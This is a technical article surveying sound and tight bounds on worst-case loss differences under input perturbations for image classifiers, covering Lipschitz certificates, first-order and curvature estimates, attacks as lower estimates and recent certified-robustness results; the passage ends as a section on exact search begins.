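# Bounds on worst-case loss differences within a perturbation ball, and how tight they are

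## Loss, perturbation balls and what a tight bound is

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep predicting correctly even when someone makes the most damaging small change to its input. Researchers have known since 2013 that neural networks often lack it. A network that classifies photographs accurately can misclassify copies whose pixels differ by amounts too small to notice. An altered input that causes such a failure is called an adversarial example. Finding one is enough to show that the model is fragile at that input, but showing that none exists takes a proof, because infinitely many inputs lie within even a tiny distance of the original. The usual proof uses a bound, a number that the model's error cannot exceed at any of those inputs.

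A related problem arises when developers compress, retrain or replace a network and want the robustness they established for the old network to hold for the new one. Whether it does depends on how much the errors of the two networks can differ near an input. Many existing bounds on this difference are correct but too large to show whether the robustness carries over.

### Scores, margins and cross-entropy

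A classifier receives an input x (for an image, the list of its pixel values) and returns a numerical score for each class. It predicts the class with the highest score. The margin is the predicted class's score minus the highest score of any other class, so when the margin is small, a small change in the scores can change the prediction.

A loss measures how badly the scores fit the right answer, and the standard choice for classifiers is cross-entropy. To compute it, one raises e to the power of each score, divides by the sum so that the results add up to 1, and reads them as probabilities. The cross-entropy loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability of the right class. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.105, a probability of one half gives ln 2, about 0.693, and a probability of 0.1 gives 2.303. Le, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*,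 write the same loss directly in terms of the scores, where s_y is the score of the right class:

loss = ln(1 + the sum of exp(s_k − s_y) over all other classes k)

Only differences between scores enter the formula. Adding 5 to every score changes nothing.

### Norms, dual norms and the perturbation ball

A norm measures the size of a change δ to an input. The maximum norm is the largest absolute change in any single coordinate, the Euclidean norm is the ordinary length of δ, and the 1-norm is the sum of the absolute changes. The perturbation ball around an input x consists of all inputs x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, for a chosen norm and radius ε. For inputs with two coordinates, the ball is a square in the maximum norm, a disc in the Euclidean norm and a diamond in the 1-norm, as Li, Xie and Li (2020) note in *SoK*, a survey of certified robustness. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*,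 cautions that the ball describes what an attacker may do, not what looks similar to a person.

The size of a perturbation ball depends on its norm as well as its radius. If all d coordinates change by the same amount, the Euclidean length of the change is √d times its maximum norm. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) uses this scaling to match radii across norms. The small colour images in CIFAR-10, a common test set, have 3,072 coordinates, so a change of 8/255 in each coordinate has a maximum norm of 0.031 and a Euclidean length of 1.74.

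Every norm has a dual norm, which measures how much a weighted sum can change. *Robust Linear Regression* (2023) defines the dual norm of a list of weights w as the largest value of w·δ over all δ of norm at most 1. Over a ball of radius ε, the largest value of w·δ is therefore ε times the dual norm of w. The dual of the maximum norm is the 1-norm, and the Euclidean norm is its own dual.

For a linear model, whose score is w·x, this solves the whole problem. In the maximum norm, lecture notes from MIT show that the best change moves each coordinate by the full ε in the direction of its weight's sign. With weights (3, −4) and ε = 0.1, this gives δ = (0.1, −0.1), and the score rises by 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7, which is 0.1 times the 1-norm of the weights. In the Euclidean norm, the best change points in the direction of the weight vector, so δ = (0.06, −0.08) and the score rises by 0.18 + 0.32 = 0.5.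 Reversing the signs of δ lowers the score by the same amounts. With thousands of coordinates, the maximum norm lets an attacker change the score far more because, as Zhao explains, the tiny contributions of many weak weights add up in the same direction.

### Three quantities

L_f(x′) is the loss of a model f at the input x′, computed against the correct class of the original input x. The worst-case loss W_f(x) is the largest value of L_f(x′) for x′ in the ball. Some papers call it the adversarial loss.

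The loss increase belongs to one model:

W_f(x) − L_f(x)

It is never negative, since the ball contains x itself. Its average over the data is what Simon-Gabriel and colleagues call adversarial damage.

The largest loss gap compares two models, f and g, at one shared input and then looks for the input where they disagree most:

the supremum of |L_f(x′) − L_g(x′)| over all x′ in the ball

The difference of worst cases also compares two models, but lets each have its own worst input:

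W_f(x) − W_g(x)

The difference between two models' worst-case losses can be much smaller than the largest difference between their losses at a single input in the ball. Suppose the input is a single number, x = 0, with ε = 0.1, and the losses are L_f(x′) = 1 + x′ and L_g(x′) = 1 − x′. Both models have loss 1 at x and a worst-case loss of 1.1, so each has a loss increase of 0.1 and the difference between their worst cases is zero. But f has its highest loss at x′ = 0.1 and g at x′ = −0.1, and at each of these points their losses differ by 0.2. Someone who compared only the worst cases would miss this difference. Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks*, identify these separate worst inputs as a main obstacle to extending ordinary learning theory to the adversarial setting, and they prove an inequality that relates the two quantities.

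### From a loss bound to a certificate

A certificate is a proof that a model's prediction is the same at every point of the perturbation ball. Cross-entropy offers a simple route to one, through a fact that *On Model Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* (2019) proves in a few lines. If the loss is below ln 2, the right class has probability above one half. The probabilities add up to 1, so no other class can match it, and the prediction is right. Now let U be a number that the loss increase cannot exceed. If

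L_f(x) + U < ln 2

then the loss stays below ln 2 on the whole ball and the model is right on the whole ball. An input with a clean loss of 0.2 has room for an increase of 0.49. When nobody knows the right class, one can compute the loss against the predicted class instead, and the same argument then shows that the prediction is constant, though it may be constantly wrong.

An input can fail this test and still be robust, because U may be larger than the true increase or because the threshold is too strict. Le and colleagues show that every wrong prediction has a loss of at least ln 2, whereas a right one can have any loss up to ln K, where K is the number of classes. For example, a ten-class model that gives the right class 0.4 and splits the rest evenly is right by a wide margin, but its loss is 0.92, which is above ln 2 (about 0.69). The two thresholds coincide only when there are two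 classes. Using scores instead of the loss avoids this problem. For each wrong class, one computes a lower bound, over the ball, on the score of the right class minus the score of that wrong class. If all these lower bounds are positive, the input is certified. Li and colleagues take this as the general form of the verification problem.

The slack in the threshold also matters when comparing models, because a model that predicts the wrong class can have a lower loss than one that predicts the right class. With ten classes, the first model can have a loss of 0.70 if it narrowly prefers a single rival to the right class, while the second has a loss of 2.2 if it gives the right class a probability of 0.11 and each rival slightly less. Le and colleagues prove that this can happen in the worst case too: at any positive radius, a model with almost no robust accuracy can have a lower worst-case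 cross-entropy than a model with perfect robust accuracy. They also found pairs of trained CIFAR-10 classifiers in which the one with the lower cross-entropy under attack made more errors under attack. A bound on the difference of worst-case losses therefore needs a threshold such as ln 2 before it supports a conclusion about predictions.

### Sound, tight and vacuous

A linear model shows what can go wrong with a bound. Suppose there are two classes, a positive score w·x means the correct one, and the loss is ln(1 + exp(−w·x)). With weights (3, −4), the input x = (0.4, 0) has a score of 1.2 and a loss of 0.263. The loss falls as the score rises, so the worst input is the one with the lowest score. *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (2020) proves that, in general, the worst perturbation lowers the score by exactly ε times the dual norm of the weights.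 In the maximum norm with ε = 0.1, the score drops to 0.5 and the loss rises to 0.474. The exact loss increase is therefore 0.211, and the model classifies every input in the ball correctly.

For deep networks no such formula exists, and Li and colleagues note that exact verification is NP-complete, so people use bounds. A crude bound for the linear model follows from the fact that the loss never changes faster than the score. The score changes by at most 0.7, so the loss increases by at most 0.7. This is a Lipschitz bound, which multiplies the size of the change by a limit on the rate of change. Hu, Leino and colleagues (2023) warn in *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* that such certificates may be very loose. Here the sum 0.263 + 0.7 is above ln 2, so the bound fails to certify an input that is in fact robust. A tighter bound considers only the scores within reach, those between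 0.5 and 1.9, where the loss changes at most 0.378 times as fast as the score. The loss then increases by at most 0.264, and the total of 0.53 is below ln 2, which certifies the input.

Both bounds are sound, meaning that the true quantity never exceeds them. A popular estimate, used by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, can fall below the true loss increase. It is ε times the dual norm of the loss's gradient at x, which here comes to 0.162, while the true increase is 0.211. They note that the estimate is exact only for infinitesimal changes and find it accurate in their experiments, but it cannot support a certificate.

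Methods for deep networks achieve soundness by replacing the set of outputs the network can produce with a larger, simpler set. Any property that holds throughout the larger set also holds for the network. According to Zhao, the larger set may include outputs that no input produces, but it must include every real one. Even when the theorem is correct, the program that implements it may not be. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes a certifier built with machine-checked proofs, and reports soundness faults in both the design and the code of earlier certifiers that were found during that work. Rounding in computer arithmetic can also cause such faults.

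Tightness has two meanings, which are often confused. A bound is tight for a class of models if some member of the class attains it or comes arbitrarily close to it. The crude bound of 0.7 is tight in this sense. For the same weights and an input with a score of −5, the true increase is 0.697, so no smaller multiple of ε times the dual norm would be correct for all two-class linear models. A bound can also be tight for a particular model and input, but the same bound is more than three times too large at x = (0.4, 0). A bound that provably cannot be improved in general may therefore still be inaccurate for a given network. To measure that accuracy, *Certified Training* (2022) computed the exact worst case for 100 test inputs with an exhaustive solver and recorded how far each approximation fell from it.

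The loosest bounds are vacuous, meaning that they are true but exclude nothing. *Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Contrastive Learning* (2023) describes an example from statistics. Many bounds on the error rate for unseen data add twice the Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a class of models can fit random labels, to the training error. Networks with weights of unlimited size can fit nearly anything, so their complexity is close to 1 and the bound exceeds 1, the highest possible error rate. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so a bound of 40 on the loss increase is not vacuous in this strict sense, but it is useless for a certificate, which requires a bound below 0.693.

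### Attacks as lower estimates

An attack searches the ball for an input with high loss. The most common one, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes repeated small steps that raise the loss and returns to the ball whenever a step leaves it. The loss it reaches belongs to an input in the ball, so the worst-case loss is at least that large. An attack can therefore prove that a model is fragile, but not that it is robust. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018) gives an example with a handwritten eight and ε = 0.1. PGD took 200 steps from each of 10 random starting points and found only images that the network still classified as an eight. An exact solver then found an image in the same ball that the network classified as a two.

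An attack and a sound upper bound together bracket the true value. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) does this for the share of test inputs on which a model can be made to fail. The adversarial examples found give a lower limit on that share, and the certificates give an upper limit. Inputs with neither an adversarial example nor a certificate remain undecided. They may be fragile, or the bound may be too loose to certify them. The bracket can be wide. On handwritten digits, *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) found that the radius a certificate could guarantee was 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the radius at which PGD succeeded.

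With two models, subtracting one lower estimate from another does not give a lower estimate of the difference. Suppose an attack reaches a loss of 0.9 on f and 0.6 on g. The difference between the worst-case losses may be more or less than 0.3, since the attack may have fallen short of either model's worst-case loss by an unknown amount. If sound upper bounds put the worst-case losses at no more than 1.0 for f and 0.8 for g, the difference lies between 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 and 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4. The largest loss gap is easier to estimate from below, because the gap between the two models' losses at any single input in the ball is a lower estimate.

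## From 2013: Lipschitz constants, gradients and curvature

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term "adversarial example" and also explained how to bound a network's sensitivity, by multiplying together the largest factors by which each layer can stretch a change in its input. The product is easy to compute and always a sound bound, but for ordinary networks it is far too large to certify anything. Much of the later work looks for a smaller bound or trains networks for which the product is small.

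### The product of the layers' norms

A function is K-Lipschitz if moving the input by some distance never moves the output by more than K times that distance. A typical layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, adds a fixed vector b and applies ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Let u and v be two inputs to the layer. The vector b cancels when one subtracts the two results, and ReLU never moves two numbers further apart, so

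‖ReLU(Wu + b) − ReLU(Wv + b)‖ ≤ ‖W(u − v)‖ ≤ ‖W‖ · ‖u − v‖

In the Euclidean norm, ‖W‖ is the spectral norm, the largest factor by which W stretches any vector. The difference that leaves one layer enters the next, so the factors multiply. For a network f with n layers,

‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ ≤ ‖W_n‖ · … · ‖W_1‖ · ‖δ‖

*Parseval Networks* (2017) gives the corresponding constants for other norms and notes that the product can grow exponentially with depth. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a systematic review, still gives the same product as the basic upper bound.

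Szegedy and colleagues calculated norms between 2.75 and 11 for the eight layers of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The product of these norms is about 793,000, so by this bound a perturbation of Euclidean length 0.01 could change the scores by up to 7,900. Szegedy and colleagues noted that although a small bound guarantees that no adversarial example exists nearby, a large one does not show that any exists.

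A two-layer network shows why the product of spectral norms can be a loose bound on the Lipschitz constant. The first layer multiplies by diag(10, 1), which stretches the first coordinate tenfold. The second layer has the weights (0.1, 1). The spectral norms are 10 and √(0.1² + 1²) ≈ 1.005, so the bound is about 10.05. But together the layers compute 0.1 · 10x₁ + x₂ = x₁ + x₂, whose Lipschitz constant is √2, about 1.41. A ReLU between the layers changes neither figure. The bound is about seven times too large because the second layer gives a weight of only 0.1 to the coordinate that the first layer stretches most. The product would be exact only if the directions of greatest stretching lined up from layer to layer.

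Computing the true constant instead is NP-hard, as *LiST* (2026) notes. Hu and colleagues suggest in *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* that any looseness in the bounds for single layers compounds with depth, which would explain why adding layers had helped certified networks so little.

### From a Lipschitz constant to a certificate

Suppose the vector of scores is K-Lipschitz in the Euclidean norm. A perturbation of length at most ε then moves the scores by some vector v of length at most Kε. The lead of the predicted class c over a rival j changes by v_c − v_j, which is at most √2 times the length of v. (It reaches this value when one score falls and the other rises by the same amount.) The prediction therefore stays the same on the whole ball if

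margin > √2 · K · ε

With K = 1 and a margin of 0.5, this certifies every radius below 0.354. With K = 793,000, certifying a radius of 0.01 would require a margin above 11,200. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on these methods, states the general version. When the same norm measures inputs and scores, the factor √2 becomes 2 for the maximum norm and 1 for the 1-norm.

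The certified radius depends only on the ratio of the margin to K. Multiplying every score by 10 multiplies both the margin and K by 10, so the radius does not change. A large margin is therefore no evidence of robustness unless K is known. In a CIFAR-10 example from Brau and colleagues, an ordinary 56-layer network has a margin of 10.2 on an image, but the margin falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 has a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same image.

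A single K for all inputs also wastes information. A good classifier is nearly constant over large regions and changes quickly between them, and its global constant reflects only the quick changes. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, therefore bounded the rate of change near the input alone. They also bounded the difference between two scores directly, which can change much more slowly than either score. Their certified radius is the largest value, over all R > 0, of

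the smaller of R and min over j ≠ c of (s_c(x) − s_j(x)) / G_j(R)

where G_j(R) is the largest dual norm of the gradient of s_c − s_j within distance R of x.

The proof follows the straight line from x to x + δ. For the prediction to change from c to j, the difference s_c − s_j must fall to zero somewhere along this line. The change in the difference is the integral of its gradient's inner product with δ, which is at most ‖δ‖ · G_j(R) in size as long as the line stays within distance R of x. So ‖δ‖ must be at least the ratio in the formula. G_j(R) doesn't bound the gradient beyond distance R, so the certified radius can't exceed R. A larger R raises this cap but can also raise G_j(R), so R is chosen to give the largest certified radius.

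The local formula can certify a much larger radius than a global bound. For example, a two-class model with one input x and score difference tanh(10x) has its decision boundary at 0, so the true radius at x = 1 is 1. The slope reaches 10 at the boundary, so a global bound certifies only 0.1. The local formula certifies about 0.83, because the slope is small except near the boundary.

Hein and Andriushchenko prove that their bound is exact for linear classifiers. For other models, one needs an upper bound on G_j(R), which is hard to find. They derive one for kernel methods and for networks with a single hidden layer, and find local constants up to eight times smaller than the global ones. The computation their method requires grows rapidly with the number of layers. Later work uses relaxation to bound local behaviour in deep networks.

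### Why a sampled constant is no certificate

*Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) estimates the local constant, which is hard to compute. It takes the gradient norms at random points in the ball and uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, to estimate the largest norm in the ball. Dividing the score difference by this estimate gives an estimated radius, called the CLEVER score. The method works on large ImageNet classifiers, and its scores broadly agreed with the sizes of the perturbations that strong attacks needed.

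But the theorem requires an upper limit on the gradient, and a sample may miss the places where the gradient is large. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) describes a case where it almost certainly does. A rounding step is added in front of a fragile network, so that each pixel value jumps between 255 levels. The rounded image looks the same and the network remains fragile, but the gradient is now zero almost everywhere. CLEVER would rate the model as constant and therefore extremely robust.

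The theorem does not apply to a function with jumps, because such a function has no Lipschitz constant. Goodfellow therefore replaces each jump with a very short, steep ramp. If the ramps cover one part in 100,000 of a single input's range, 1,000 random samples have a 99% chance of missing all of them, although the slope on a ramp is 100,000 times the average slope. For any finite sample size, some function of this kind has ramps so narrow that the samples will probably miss them.

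Weng, Zhang and colleagues, who developed CLEVER, responded in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) with a method for models that contain a step of this kind. The method uses a differentiable substitute for the step when computing gradients, and they tested it on a 121-layer ImageNet network. It works only when the user knows which step hides the gradient. Goodfellow had already pointed out that numerical saturation inside a network can cause the same failure without any warning. Even with informative gradients, CLEVER only estimates a bound, and the estimate can lie on the wrong side of the true value.

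### Lipschitz constants of common losses

Turning a bound on the scores into a bound on the loss requires knowing how quickly the loss changes with the scores. In the table, r is the score of the correct class minus the score of the wrong class in a two-class problem.

| Loss | Formula | Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | ln(1 + exp(−r)) | 1 in r |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − r) | 1 in r |
| Cross-entropy | ln(1 + sum of exp(s_k − s_y) over k ≠ y) | √2 in the Euclidean norm of the scores, 2 in their maximum norm |
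| Squared error | (s − t)² for a target t | none in general; 2B if s stays within B of t |
| Zero-one error | 1 for a wrong prediction, 0 for a right one | none, because it jumps |

The Lipschitz constants for cross-entropy come from its gradient with respect to the class scores. The derivative for a wrong class's score is that class's probability, and for the right class it is the probability minus 1. The gradient is longest when the right class has almost no probability and one wrong class has nearly all of it. The entries for those two classes then approach −1 and 1, so the gradient's Euclidean length approaches √2 and its 1-norm approaches 2.

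A network with K-Lipschitz scores therefore has a loss increase of at most √2 · K · ε, the same quantity that the margin has to exceed. For confident predictions this bound is wasteful, because cross-entropy is nearly flat there. A sharper one uses the formula directly. Let D = √2 · K · ε. Each difference s_k − s_y rises by at most D, so each exponential grows by a factor of at most e^D, and

W_f(x) ≤ ln(1 + e^D · (e^(L_f(x)) − 1))

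For a clean loss of 0.2 and D = 0.6, the simple bound on the worst-case loss is 0.8, which is above ln 2 and so does not certify the input. The sharper bound is 0.34, which does, and it requires no more information about the network.

### The first-order estimate and the curvature it omits

Lipschitz bounds use the steepest slope anywhere in a region. The first-order estimate, ε times the dual norm of the loss gradient ∇L_f(x), uses only the slope at x. It is exact when the loss is linear in the ball, but curvature can make the true increase larger.

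Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, showed what has to be added to make it sound. They define γ as the largest deviation from linearity in the ball:

γ = max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of |L_f(x + δ) − L_f(x) − δ · ∇L_f(x)|

The triangle inequality then gives

loss increase ≤ ε · (dual norm of ∇L_f(x)) + γ

In the previous section's linear model, with weights (3, −4) and ε = 0.1, the gradient term was 0.162 and the true increase in loss was 0.211. The largest deviation is 0.049, so the bound is 0.162 + 0.049 = 0.211, which is tight for that model and input.

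Finding γ for a deep network is as hard as finding the worst-case loss, because both require maximizing a complicated function over the same ball. Qin and colleagues searched for γ with 50 steps of gradient ascent. This can underestimate γ, so adding the result to the gradient term does not give a certificate. They used γ mainly to study and improve training.

For a sound version, one can replace γ with a bound on the curvature. A loss is β-smooth if its gradient never changes by more than β times the distance moved, with the gradient measured in the dual norm. At a distance t from x, the slope differs from the slope at x by at most βt. Adding this up from 0 to ε gives γ ≤ βε²/2, and so

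loss increase ≤ ε · (dual norm of ∇L_f(x)) + βε²/2

For the logistic loss of a linear model, β is at most a quarter of the squared dual norm of the weights. In the example this is 49/4 = 12.25, and the bound on the loss increase is 0.162 + 0.061 = 0.223. This is much closer to the true increase of 0.211 than the Lipschitz bound of 0.7 is.

Deep networks lose most of this advantage, because the bound on β also contains a product over layers. *Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization* (2018) bounds β by the product of all the layers' norms, times the sum of the partial products from the first layer up to each layer. For ten layers the bound is 10 if every layer has norm 1, and about 2.1 million if every layer has norm 2. The bound also requires smooth activation functions. A ReLU network's gradient jumps wherever a unit switches on or off, so in general no finite β exists.

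Comparing the two terms of the smooth bound also shows when the first-order estimate is reliable. The gradient term is proportional to ε and the curvature term to ε², and they are equal at ε = 2 · (dual norm of the gradient) / β. In the example this is 0.26, so the estimate is fairly safe at a radius of 0.1. If the weights are multiplied by ten, to (30, −40), the model is very confident on an input with a score of 6, and its loss there is 0.0025. The first-order estimate of the increase at ε = 0.1 is 0.017. But the score can fall by 7, to −1, where the prediction is wrong and the loss is 1.31, so the estimate is about 76 times too small. The two terms are now equal at a radius of 0.0003. A small gradient at a confident prediction is therefore weak evidence of robustness.

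Training can make the problem worse. Adversarial training computes an attack on each training input and then lowers the loss on the attacked input. Using attacks of only one or two gradient steps saves time, but training can then lower the loss by curving the loss surface so that short attacks fail. On CIFAR-10, at a maximum-norm radius of 8/255, Qin and colleagues found that γ was around 10 when training used one or two steps and around 0.1 when it used four or more. A deviation of 10 makes the first-order estimate useless for certification, since a certificate has room for an increase of less than 0.693. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) connects the same linearity error to catastrophic overfitting, in which a network trained on one-step attacks suddenly loses its robustness to stronger ones.

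Both papers penalise the deviation during training. Qin and colleagues compared a network trained with this penalty to an adversarially trained one of the same design. The adversarially trained network's accuracy fell from 56.8% under their weakest attack to 48.8% under their strongest, while the penalised network's fell from 54.2% to 51.1%. The straighter loss surface thus made accuracy under weak attacks a better predictor of accuracy under strong ones, although none of these figures is guaranteed to hold against other attacks.

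### How much could Lipschitz certificates achieve?

By 2018, certificates from Lipschitz constants covered only small radii. Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018), in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, argued that the Lipschitz constant itself did not cause this limitation. If any two data points of different classes are more than c apart, there is a function with Lipschitz constant 2/c that correctly classifies every data point and everything less than c/2 from it. Their construction puts a cone on each data point. The function is 1 or −1 at the point, depending on its class, and changes linearly to 0 at distance c/2.

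Classes in real image data are far enough apart for such a function to exist. In CIFAR-10, 95% of images are at least 4.58 from the nearest image of another class in the Euclidean norm, and at least 0.392 in the maximum norm. A suitable Lipschitz function could certify 95% of the data at half these distances, which is a radius of 2.29 in the Euclidean norm or 0.196 in the maximum norm. The maximum-norm radius is about 50/255, or about six times the usual test radius of 8/255.

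This proves that such a function exists, not that anyone can learn it from examples. Huster and colleagues acknowledge that their cones would probably do badly on new images. But they argue that poor generalisation doesn't explain the limits of existing methods, because certificates were about as weak on the training data as on new data. They trained two-layer networks on handwritten digits with a penalty on the product of the norms. Strengthening the penalty extended the certified region at first, but then reduced ordinary accuracy and stopped extending the region.

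They blame the way people compute and control the constant. The function |x| has a Lipschitz constant of 1. A ReLU network can compute it by turning x into (x, −x), applying ReLU and adding the results, but in the maximum norm the product of this network's layer norms is 2. Huster and colleagues prove that no ReLU network that computes |x| has a smaller product. They show that all the changes in a function's slope, plus the size of the slope at each end, add up to at most twice the product. For |x| the total is 2 + 1 + 1 = 4, so the product is at least 2. The function sin x also has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but its slope never stops changing, so no finite product is enough to approximate it everywhere. Penalising the product therefore penalises steepness and also the bends that a classifier needs.

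The theorem covers the maximum norm. Huster and colleagues extend it to the Euclidean norm by assuming that a matrix's spectral norm never exceeds its maximum-norm counterpart, which is false. The column (1, 1), for example, has a spectral norm of √2 but a maximum-norm value of 1. Brau and colleagues report that Anil, Lucas and Grosse found a related obstacle in 2019 that does not depend on this assumption: ReLU networks with constrained norms cannot represent |x| without shrinking the gradient as it passes through the network.

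Anil, Lucas and Grosse also overcame the obstacle by replacing ReLU with an activation function that sorts small groups of values in descending order. Sorting (x, −x) gives (|x|, −|x|), and a last layer that keeps the first entry returns |x|. Every layer now has a maximum norm of 1, so the product of these norms equals the true constant. They proved that networks of this type can approximate any Lipschitz function while keeping its constant. According to Brau and colleagues, Murari and colleagues proved the same in 2025 for ReLU networks in which each layer adds its result to its input. Both theorems concern functions with a single output, and the question is open for the score vectors of ordinary classifiers.

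So the representational failure that Huster and colleagues identified was real but specific to particular architectures. It is less clear whether a fixed Lipschitz constant still hinders training. *LiST* argues that holding the constant at exactly 1 often keeps networks from reaching the large margins that certificates need, and treats it as adjustable.

### Networks built with a small constant

Most current designs give every layer a Lipschitz constant of 1, usually by making its weight matrix orthogonal. An orthogonal matrix preserves the length of every vector, so it stretches no direction more than another, and the mismatch in the diag(10, 1) example cannot arise between such layers.

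*Parseval Networks* keeps weight matrices approximately orthogonal by adding a penalty to the training loss. Other methods keep them exactly orthogonal, either by computing them with a formula whose result is always orthogonal or by using an optimiser that moves only from one orthogonal matrix to another.

A Lipschitz constant of 1 is not enough for useful certificates, because the margins may be tiny. Developers therefore also choose a training loss that rewards margins above √2 · ε. Certification then takes little compute, since one run of the network gives the scores and dividing the margin by √2 gives the radius.

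Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, scaled this approach to networks with up to two billion parameters. Their optimiser keeps the matrices orthogonal, and their network shifts image features instead of using convolutions, the usual way to combine neighbouring pixels. They prove that a convolution on a single channel preserves all distances only if it is a shift, possibly with a change of sign. The table compares their network with BRONet (Lai and colleagues, 2025). Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and certifies at the stated Euclidean radius. For these results, neither network was trained on generated images.

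| Dataset | Network | Accuracy without attack | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | BRONet | 54.3% | 40.2% | 29.1% | 20.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | 57.4% | 44.1% | 31.9% | 22.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | BRONet | 41.2% | 29.0% | 19.0% | 12.1% |
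| Tiny-ImageNet | LipNeXt | 45.5% | 35.0% | 25.9% | 18.0% |
| ImageNet | BRONet | 49.3% | 37.6% | – | – |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt | 57.0% | 41.2% | – | – |

These radii are small. A Euclidean length of 36/255, spread evenly over the 3,072 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image, changes each coordinate by about two thirds of a brightness level on a scale of 0 to 255. At a radius of 1, a LipNeXt model trained for that radius certifies 22.4% of ImageNet images, and its accuracy without attack drops to 41.0%.

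With extra training images from a generative model, LipNeXt certifies 81.7%, 68.6% and 55.8% of CIFAR-10 at the three radii, against 78.3%, 67.4% and 54.5% for BRONet. But 55.8% at a radius of 0.42 is far from the 95% at 2.29 that Huster and colleagues showed to be possible on known data. The reason for the shortfall seems to have changed since 2018, when networks could not even fit the training data with large margins. Generalisation, which Huster and colleagues had set aside, now appears to be a large part of the problem. When Hu and colleagues enlarged LipNeXt further without extra data, its ordinary accuracy kept rising but its certified accuracy fell, which they attribute to overfitting on small datasets. Brau and colleagues cite a 2025 measurement by Prach and Lampert in which each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set added about five percentage points of certified accuracy.

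Lipschitz bounds are still mostly unavailable for transformers, the architecture behind language models. Attention layers multiply together quantities that depend on the input, so their output's rate of change grows with the input without limit. Some variants replace attention with a Lipschitz operation, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those for convolutional networks.

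Errors in computing the constant also matter, because the certified radius is inversely proportional to it. Many programs estimate the spectral norm by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a trial vector by the matrix and its transpose, and approaches the true norm from below. For diag(10, 1), the trial vector (1, 1) gives a first estimate of 7.1 instead of 10, which would make the certified radius 1.4 times too large. More steps shrink the error, but any remaining error makes the radius unsafely large. Brau and colleagues recommend methods that approach the norm from above.

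### Segmentation and unreachable outputs

*Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) applies Lipschitz certificates to networks that assign a class to every pixel of an image. Each pixel has its own margin and therefore its own certified radius. But an attacker has one perturbation for the whole image, and changing one pixel's scores uses up part of the total change that the Lipschitz constant allows. In the Euclidean norm, an attacker can change the classes of a set of pixels only if the squares of their radii add up to at most ε². Adding the squared radii from the smallest up, and stopping before the sum exceeds ε², therefore gives an upper bound on the number of pixels that can change class.

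Suppose four correctly classified pixels have certified radii of 0.05, 0.08, 0.09 and 0.2, and ε = 0.1. If each pixel is considered separately, only the fourth is certified at ε, so the certified pixel accuracy is 25%. But the squares of the first two radii add up to 0.0089, which is below ε² = 0.01, and the third brings the sum to 0.017. An attacker can therefore change at most two of the four pixels, which raises the certified pixel accuracy to 50%.

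On Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, the method certified a pixel accuracy of 81.80% at ε = 0.1 and 77.34% at ε = 0.17, in about 0.1 seconds per image. Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and gives a guarantee that holds with high probability. Its best results were 83.13% and 84.84%, but they came from a different network without a Lipschitz constraint and took about a minute per image. The images have over three million coordinates, so a perturbation of length 0.1, spread evenly, changes each coordinate by little more than a hundredth of a brightness level.

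Massena and colleagues call their own bound pessimistic. It allows for every shift of the output with length up to K · ε, although the network may be unable to produce most of these shifts from any input in the ball. The diag(10, 1) example has the same kind of slack, which can remain even when K is exact, because one number cannot describe which directions of change are possible. Massena and colleagues also attacked 500 images of cats and dogs and compared the resulting accuracy with the certified accuracy. The gap widened as ε grew, and they name unreachable outputs as one of the causes. The attacks may also have missed the worst inputs, which would explain some of the gap.

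## From 2017: bounds computed by relaxation and exact search

A Lipschitz constant summarises a network's sensitivity in one number. From 2017 on, researchers increasingly worked out which values each neuron can take as the input varies within the perturbation ball. Some methods compute the exact worst case, but their running time can grow exponentially with network size. Others quickly compute a sound bound, and the best current verifiers combine both approaches.

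### Why the exact worst case is hard to find

Once we fix whether each ReLU passes its input on or returns 0, the network becomes a linear function, and a linear program can find its largest value over the inputs that fit those choices. Each linear program is easy to solve, but there may be up to 2ⁿ of them, where n is the number of unstable ReLUs, meaning those whose input can take either sign within the ball.

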